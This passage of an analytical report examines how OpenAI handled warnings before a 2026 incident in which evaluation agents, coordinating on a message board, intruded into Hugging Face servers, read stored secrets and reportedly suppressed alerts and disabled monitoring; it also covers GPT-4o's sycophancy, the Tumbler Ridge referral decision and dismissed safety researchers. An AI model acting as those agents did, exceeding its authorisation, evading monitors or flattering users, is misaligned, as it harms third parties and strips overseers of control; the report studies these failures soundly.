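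The form of the warnings also made staff more likely to interpret them as security problems. OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons about its next step, and flags signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents but did not run on these evaluations. The June alert therefore reached staff as a pattern of network traffic, and the July alert followed an outage. The agents' reasoning, as summarised by OpenAI, was far more explicit. One agent remarked that its group had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and another recognised that its actions were arguably unauthorised.

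OpenAI now accepts that this sort of behaviour does not fit neatly into its traditional safety or security categories. The company writes that recognising it can require several specialist teams, including alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour). The on-call staff may therefore have been fully competent in network security but not competent, on their own, to decide whether this evaluation should continue.

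### The revised response rules

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the intrusion. The monitors are connected to a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

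OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for safety incidents. The procedure will list the behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also name the teams that must respond and set out who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. In August much of this was still only planned, and OpenAI had not published the list or said which posts would hold these powers.

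The most valuable change is that, under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless the teams find a sufficient reason to continue. In June the evaluation continued because nobody had found a sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule suits an organisation with many newcomers, because a security engineer who knows little about model behaviour can make the right decision by saying they are unsure, and the company needs its scarcer specialists only to justify continuing.

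Every pause uses computing time and delays somebody's research, so staff will be tempted to label warnings "false positives" too readily. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some valid warnings about training environments as false alarms when their workload grew. At OpenAI, the number of alerts that arrive at once will affect how carefully teams can judge each one in half an hour.

Some of the staff who answer pages may also be new to their duties. In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one unnamed source in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI confirms that it moved staff to security, safety and alignment but gives no numbers. Its published plan includes no training or minimum experience for responders.

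### The new rules and the June alert

Applied literally, the 30-minute rule would have paused the evaluation on 27 June, because the responders could not have shown that the alert was false. It was genuine, and they had confirmed that agents were moving through the network in a way nobody intended.

A responder could easily have reached a different result under the same rule, though. The automatic duty to pause applies to the most severe alerts, and a port sweep during a hacking test might not have received that rating. The responder could also have taken "false positive" to mean there was no intruder, which was true, and closed the alert within minutes. The planned list of behaviours that require escalation would do more to prevent this error. It includes unauthorised coordination between agents, so staff would have had to report the message board whether or not they found it alarming.

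The rules would also have affected the other warnings, in different ways:

| Warning | Likely effect of the new rules | What still depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Late May sighting | The team would have had to escalate what it saw | Whether the team recognised a few notes as coordination |
| 27 June alert | A pause, unless staff showed a false alarm within 30 minutes | How staff rated a port sweep, and whether they counted a known test as a false alarm |
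| 5 July compromise | A named person would have had to approve the restart | Whether that person learned about the board and asked what the model had learned |
| 19 July alert | A pause by about 13:03 UTC, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43 | Whether staff could tell which runs to stop |

The time in the last row is counted from the alert at 12:03 and allows 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for the teams' judgement. This is a best case, because the alert came from the network monitoring tool rather than a chain-of-thought monitor, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later, so they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI says it is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company.

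The agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters, so an hour would have been short compared with the main intrusion. It would still have been too long to prevent the first losses. On 11 July the agents obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials on the board.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but flattering, because the company improved its monitors' ability to spot these behaviours after studying this incident. Even if the claim is true, the page would have come about two weeks after the June alert, which someone had already read and traced to its source. Better monitoring can warn staff sooner, but it cannot ensure that they understand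 the warning.

Response time is also counted only if an alert appears. According to the California lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent can do that, a rule for responders has to cover silent monitors as well as alerts.

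### The charge of negligence

Some outside security specialists judged the response harshly. Jake Williams, who advises clients of the cybersecurity research firm IANS, argued that OpenAI's security team plainly knew its agents were exploiting the shared service but did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. He called this "nothing short of negligence" in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Jessica Hebenstreit, another IANS adviser, welcomed the postmortem's publication but thought its details made OpenAI look worse because they revealed so many failures and missing controls.

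Williams's criticism is strongest for the restart in July. By then the responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and they let the evaluations resume two days later. As precautions, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new work and restricted the requests that agents could make. These measures blocked known routes, but the responders had just seen agents find an unknown one and had reason to watch for another. Williams's criticism is a professional opinion based on published documents, and no court has found OpenAI negligent.

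OpenAI's main defence is hindsight. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it says they "should have", which is a much fuller admission. It also says in the summary that weaknesses in responding to and escalating early warnings contributed to the incident.

The June decision is partly excusable. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, so the on-call staff had no earlier example to learn from, and few people would have predicted an attack on another company from a port sweep. The failures to pass on information are harder to excuse. Staff did not need to foresee the events of July to report in May that agents had reached the internet against the rules, or to tell the leaders on 5 July about a message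 board that responders had already found.

OpenAI's account also omits what an outsider would need to decide whether this was a failure of competence, staffing or authority. It does not include the number of responders on duty, the number of alerts they were handling, the hours they had worked, or their training and experience. All three alerts came on weekends: Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July (the Independence Day weekend) and Sunday 19 July, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Many organisations have fewer specialists on call at such times, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did. The account therefore does not show whether rapid hiring or tired staff caused the errors.

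The outside review could not fill these gaps because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reported. That excluded the late May sighting, the June advice and the discovery of the compromise on 5 July. METR thanked the company for arranging conversations with staff and providing about 1,300 agent transcripts, and considered this an excellent precedent for independent investigation. It was a good precedent for studying the agents, but the review largely excluded the people who had judged the warnings. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company has since dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly passing sensitive information to outsiders, including an external review group,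 without following procedure, and that the researchers maintain they acted within their duties.

### Investigations and lawsuits

American officials began asking for the missing records before OpenAI published its report. On 4 August, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve all its records of the breach. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced an investigation on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). His office sent a subpoena the same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

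In September, senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He considered it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026), and he directed this criticism at the leadership's decisions (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Leaders are partly responsible for the June advice, since they decide whether on-call staff have clear powers and somebody to consult.

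Other governments had questions about OpenAI's judgement too. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reported that the company's models gained unauthorised access to several Australian government websites during training in June, and that on 28 September it apologised and admitted it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner. OpenAI promised that a group of independent Australian experts would recommend better incident reporting by the end of the year. European rules may not have required OpenAI to report on the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explained that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving their most powerful general-purpose models only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release this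 one.

California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already served the company with an investigative subpoena, as Law360 reported on 1 October in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

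No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned agents. The Indian Express article gives some support to the claim about culture. Five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders since before late 2022, but those concerns were mainly about outsiders stealing the company's technology. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

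California's lawsuit could produce evidence about who knew what in May and June. Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Neither measure would determine what staff who respond to alerts need to know.

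## When specialists warn and someone else decides

The on-call staff who answered OpenAI's June 2026 alert did not know enough to see how serious it was. In two earlier cases at the company, by most accounts, some employees did sense a danger and spoke up, but the company overruled them. One case concerned an update to ChatGPT and the other a user who later killed eight people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

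On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which could harm someone in a mental health crisis. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

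According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the checks before release gave conflicting results. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy.

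OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

The most persuasive measurement, the A/B test, was not an independent check. The update had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been restraining sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on it. The testers were better placed to notice the fault because they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour. Somebody who knew how the company had trained the update could have pointed out the problem with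 the A/B test. OpenAI does not say who made the decision or whether that person knew how the update had been trained.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison (2025)). This is fair, but the testers had also given the decision-maker little information, because "slightly off" does not describe a harm, who might suffer it or how likely it is. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's mood back. They might have turned the testers' impression into a test within days, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

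OpenAI has not published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. If testers had doubts about most of them, a rule that any doubt blocks a release would have stopped most of those updates. Without figures on how often such doubts proved unfounded, it is hard to tell how much weight they deserved in April 2025.

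OpenAI has since required staff to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block one. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for volunteers. However, the testers did not gain a veto, so a decision-maker could still overrule them by approving the behaviour they had questioned. OpenAI also did not define how strong a doubt must be to stop a launch.

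### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's detection systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

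OpenAI accepts that its staff considered a referral, but it is unclear from the public record who made the final decision. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, draws on the same reporting but attributes the decision to the company's leadership. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that in November the plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits were claiming that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

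In its own lawsuit, filed on 21 September, British Columbia makes the most serious version of the claim, alleging that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report. OpenAI maintains that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, and no court has ruled on these claims.

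Edelson quotes the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". News reports of OpenAI's statement differ by one word. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, refers to a "credible or imminent" plan, while eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* refers to a "credible and imminent" one. A credible threat that was not imminent would meet the first version but not the second. OpenAI used "imminent and credible" in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, in late February 2026, so the stricter wording is probably correct.

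In the letter OpenAI also said it had made its criteria more flexible, because a user who poses a danger may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. This implies that reviewers had previously looked for those details. People trained in threat assessment also consider other signs, such as whether a person is getting hold of weapons, studying earlier attacks or losing the relationships that might hold them back.

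The public record does not show that anyone who judged the account had such training. OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team trained on our usage policies" in a blog post quoted by CP24 (2026). Knowing the usage policies qualifies someone to decide whether to close an account, and the reviewers got that decision right, but judging whether the user was dangerous was a different task. In its letter to Solomon, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, the company said that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help with difficult cases, and that it had begun working with them and with law enforcement experts "several months ago". This work therefore probably began after June 2025. Still, one of the dozen employees may have had a police or clinical background that OpenAI has not mentioned.

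OpenAI told Solomon that under its new protocol it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. If so, the same messages would lead to opposite decisions under the old and new criteria, and the earlier failure lay at least partly in the rule that reviewers had to apply. However, OpenAI said this after the attack, when the threat was easier to recognise.

Looser criteria also don't affect cases that reviewers closed under the old ones unless somebody reopens them. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March Solomon asked Altman to have staff recheck every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year. Canadian ministers had already threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practice quickly.

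After OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, she opened a second one, which the company discovered only after the police had named her, eWEEK reported. Because OpenAI had banned her without referring the case, nobody outside the company knew there was anything to watch for.

Evidence that could show whether a trained reader would have seen the danger is becoming public. OpenAI argues that none of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three beginning in November 2025. The province and the school district, which wanted the records open, counted more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026).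 The redactions cover advice on making explosives and other weapons, which may be some of the most telling material. To judge the June 2025 decision fairly, readers will have to set aside everything she wrote after it.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce information about its policies and practices, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI's internal rules may therefore take longer to emerge.

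### Reasons for a high reporting threshold

A company has good reasons not to call the police whenever a conversation alarms someone. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Many people write violent fiction or describe thoughts they will never act on, and some tell a chatbot what they would not tell anyone else. They may stop if they expect the company to report them. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

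Even accurate reviewers would raise many false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose they examine 100,000 flagged accounts, and ten of the users will attack someone. If the reviewers recognise nine of the ten and wrongly suspect 1% of the others, they send the police nine real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the danger is rare.

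| Reviewers' performance on 100,000 accounts, ten of them dangerous | Real warnings | False alarms | False alarms per real warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise nine attackers, wrongly suspect 1% of the others | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |
| Apply a higher threshold: recognise three, wrongly suspect 0.1% | 3 | 100 | 33 |
| Have more skill: recognise nine, wrongly suspect 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 11 |

If the reviewers stay the same, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attackers. More skilled reviewers can reduce false alarms without missing more attackers. A company whose reviewers know little about violence therefore has more reason to set a high threshold, and will miss more warnings by doing so than a company with skilled reviewers would.

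How much training can improve skill is uncertain. Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (1993). Of the patients clinicians had expected to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not worried them. The clinicians did only a little better than chance, even though they had met the patients in person. The last row of the table is therefore probably optimistic for reviewers who see only text.

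OpenAI's lawyers also argue that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, Infobae reported. They were responding to the husband of one of the victims, who had cited the duty that California places on psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. If the court agrees with the lawyers, OpenAI will have had no such duty to warn anyone. Its reviewers still had to make a similar judgement about whether a user was dangerous, without the licence that shows a therapist has trained for it.

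### Deference to expertise

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) describes a different way to handle specialists' warnings. It examines high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which have few serious accidents despite many opportunities for them. One of the five habits it identifies is deference to expertise. Decisions normally follow rank, but when something unexpected happens, they move to whoever knows most about the problem, even if that person is junior, and return to the usual managers afterwards.

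*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority, and the obligation, to suspend operations immediately if they saw a danger. Superiors might criticise the sailor's judgement afterwards but would not punish an honest mistake.

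Weick and Sutcliffe distinguished expertise from both rank and the title of expert. In the GPT-4o case, deferring to expertise would have meant asking the uneasy testers what exactly bothered them and holding the update until someone had found out. It is less obvious who should have decided in the Tumbler Ridge case. The two reviewers who reportedly wanted to call the police knew the conversations best, but they and the colleagues who disagreed may all have known little about violence. If an organisation lacks the relevant expertise, the decision-maker has to notice this and find a specialist elsewhere.

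Specialists also disagree, and someone without their knowledge then has to choose between them. Specialists' training can influence what they notice. In June 2026, the on-call staff treated an alert about model behaviour as a network security matter because that was their field. A police officer who has seen threats carried out may refer too many users, while a privacy lawyer may refer too few.

Specialists can be confident and still miss a problem in their own field. In 1946 the radiologist John Caffey described infants with unexplained fractures, yet doctors did not widely recognise abuse as a cause until Henry Kempe and colleagues published *The Battered-Child Syndrome* in 1962. The sociologist Ron Westrum argued that paediatricians had overestimated how likely they would be to know about such abuse if it were happening. An executive who had deferred to paediatricians, the most obvious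 experts, would have got the wrong answer.

Research on high-reliability organisations consists largely of case studies of organisations with good records, so it cannot show how many others deferred to expertise and had accidents anyway. The aircraft carrier crews in these studies also trained constantly, and a sailor who stopped a landing soon learned whether the deck had been clear. In an AI company where most staff arrived within the past year, managers may not know who the expert is, and they may never learn whether a specialist's warning was right.

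Deferring to specialists' warnings is easiest to justify when stopping does little harm and is easy to reverse. Holding back a routine update for a week meets both conditions, so a few experienced testers' unease should have been enough to delay it. A company can't undo a police visit to an innocent teenager, but deciding not to call the police can be worse. In such cases, one reviewer's alarm should quickly lead to a second opinion from someone trained in threat assessment, which is roughly what OpenAI says it now provides for difficult cases.

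### The dismissals of October 2026

Deferring to specialists also requires that they be willing to speak. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their review of the Hugging Face attack. He and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on keeping models' chains of thought readable, so that people can check what a model is planning.

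The *Wall Street Journal* gives the fullest account, in an article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, helped METR analyse the records of the attack. He denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

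According to the researchers, each heard a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni understood the reason to be that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal that companies should avoid models whose reasoning people cannot read, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and believe the reasons were a pretext.

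OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders said on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express published the full statement, which refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described but gives no details. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

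There is some evidence on each side, and outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. A company may legitimately protect the design of its models, and employers often keep the details of dismissals private. OpenAI had also tolerated strong criticism from these researchers. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). But OpenAI has published no evidence of the larger breach. Podcast host Rob Wiblin thought the stated reasons were weak and probably a pretext, given that they differed for three people dismissed in simultaneous meetings (Wiblin, *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). However, an investigation that began with one leak could have uncovered different violations by different people.

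Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared and with whom, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also raised a *New York Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the warning was far more specific than "slightly off", and the executives who could have acted on it put the schedule first.

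### Effects on staff's readiness to speak

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff may go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. Safety concerns go to the Compliance team, which consults specialists and may pass the concerns to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The team checks whether the right people made a decision "based on sufficient information", but it does not have to judge whether the decision was correct. The policy sets no deadline for safety concerns, although OpenAI promises an update on misconduct reports within 30 days in most cases.

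Outside safety organisations such as METR are not on the list of authorities. The policy also treats the use of unapproved communication channels as possible misconduct. An employee therefore needs the company's permission to talk to an assessor about a danger, and could break a rule by using the wrong app. Korbak believed he had permission to talk to METR and still lost his job. Colleagues who do not know what he did wrong, if anything, may decide it is safest to say less.

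The evidence that OpenAI staff are afraid to raise safety concerns comes mainly from the researchers themselves. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both researchers have a stake in the dispute, and no independent survey has tested the claim. OpenAI says that "spirited and highly critical" safety debates happen there every day.

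A fall in the number of warnings could mean fewer problems or more fear of raising them. Amy Edmondson's study of hospital nursing units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), found more recorded medication errors in units whose nurses rated their managers more highly. She concluded that nurses there were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. To learn whether the dismissals have silenced anyone, OpenAI would need anonymous surveys, or a comparison of what staff report with faults found in other ways.

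Clearer rules might help more than assurances. Korbak wants companies to specify how staff may deal with auditors. In mid-October Anthropic announced that METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture, so they can at least tell in advance which subjects are off limits.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts one of them, Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms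 the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The rules protect trade secrets and reduce the risk of an accidental breach. But an employee who is not on the list and wants to give a confidential warning would have to go to a regulator or Congress instead of Apollo.

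## How errors get through when expert posts are cut

If a company abolishes an expert's post, leaves it vacant or moves the expert to other work, it may lose the expert's knowledge. By contrast, an employee who is afraid to give a warning still knows about the danger, and somebody may eventually ask. How much the loss harms error detection (noticing a mistake or danger early enough to correct it) depends on whether the remaining staff can spot the kinds of error that the expert saw.

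### Three checkers or two

Suppose three people check the plan for a dangerous test, each without knowing what the others think, and each catches 70% of the errors in it. An error has a 30% chance of getting past one checker and a 2.7% chance of getting past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the company removes one of them, 9% of errors get through. For n independent checkers who each catch a share c of the errors:

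share missed = (1 − c)ⁿ

In this example everyone can see every kind of error, so it makes no difference who leaves. Now suppose that only a specialist can see a certain share of the errors, s. A laboratory step might look harmless to anyone who has never grown the organism, for instance. The specialist catches 70% of these errors and, like everyone else, 70% of the ordinary ones, while the two generalists catch only ordinary errors. The formulas become:

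share missed with the specialist = (1 − s)(1 − c)³ + s(1 − c)

share missed without the specialist = (1 − s)(1 − c)² + s

If 5% of errors are of the specialist kind, the full team misses about 4.1% of all errors, while two generalists on their own miss about 13.6%.

| Team | Ordinary errors missed | Specialist errors missed | All errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist and two generalists | 2.7% | 30% | 4.1% |
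| Two generalists | 9% | 100% | 13.6% |
| Three generalists | 2.7% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Ten generalists | Almost none | 100% | 5.0% |

Removing the specialist multiplies the missed errors by 3.3, as does removing any one of three equal checkers. Replacing the specialist with a third generalist only partly fills the gap, because the team still misses nearly twice as many errors as it did with the specialist. Even ten generalists miss 5% of errors, more than the original team of three. A company that moves a capable product engineer into a biologist's post may therefore have much weaker checks even though the team is full.

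The 70% and the 5% are invented. The formulas also assume that the company corrects every error that any checker reports, which OpenAI did not do when its testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update. They treat all errors as equally serious, although the errors that only a specialist can see may do the most harm.

### Why real checkers miss the same errors

Real checkers are less independent than the formulas require, because people with similar training tend to find the same errors hard to catch. Suppose 80% of errors are easy, and each checker catches 85% of them, while the other 20% are hard, and each checker catches only 10%. Each person still catches 70% of errors overall (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1). Three such people together miss 14.9% of errors, compared with 2.7% if they were independent. Two of them miss 18%, so the third adds little, because most of what the first two miss is hard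 for the third as well.

If the third reviewer has a different background and catches 70% of both kinds of error, the team misses only 5.4%. So a company can cut one of three interchangeable reviewers and miss modestly more errors, but it will miss far more if it cuts the one reviewer who knows something the others do not.

Checkers also rely on one another. If the first catches 70% of errors, the second trusts the first and catches 50% of what is left, and the third catches 40% of the remainder, together they miss 9%. Two people who each caught 70% independently would also miss 9%. When a person leaves, their work usually still has to be done. If the two remaining generalists take on the specialist's share of ordinary checking and each then catches 60% of ordinary errors instead of 70%, together they miss about 20% of all errors.

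### Unowned questions, outside advice and uncounted errors

Specialists check what colleagues send them, and they also raise questions nobody else has asked, because they are responsible for the subject. When a specialist's post is cut, there may be nobody responsible for the subject, and each remaining colleague can reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it.

Companies often plan to buy the missing expertise from consultants. This works only if someone inside the company knows when to call them, what to ask and whether to believe the answer. British nuclear regulators expect operators to keep this ability in-house and call it being an "intelligent customer". AI companies need it too. If an outside laboratory reports that a model gave no useful help with a pathogen, someone at the company has to judge whether the testers set hard enough tasks and gave the model the best available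 tools.

Managers may not notice the loss, because a company can count the errors that staff catch but not the ones they miss. Of 1,000 errors, the team with the specialist catches about 959 and the two generalists catch about 864. Reported problems fall by about a tenth, and an executive who sees only that figure may conclude that the work has improved.

Reviewers can estimate how many errors they have missed by working separately and comparing their lists, but the estimate covers only errors they are able to see. If their lists mostly match, few of those errors probably remain. In the example, each generalist finds 665 errors and about 466 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 665 × 665 ÷ 466, or about 950. That matches the number of ordinary errors but leaves out the 50 that only the specialist could have seen. A better test is to have an outside specialist plant errors in the work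 and count how many the team finds.

### Flixborough, 1974

An explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in eastern England, killed 28 people on 1 June 1974. The works made a raw material for nylon, and in one section large quantities of cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed under pressure at 155°C through a chain of six reactors. A court of inquiry heard 173 witnesses and traced the explosion to a temporary pipe that staff had fitted two months earlier (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975).

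The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early that year. While Nypro looked for a replacement, it asked the services engineer, whose background was mainly electrical, to coordinate the engineering department. The court considered him unqualified for this role and thought Nypro should not have given it to him "even for a short while". None of the other engineers in the department was a professionally qualified mechanical engineer, and the managing director and the general works manager were both chemical engineers.

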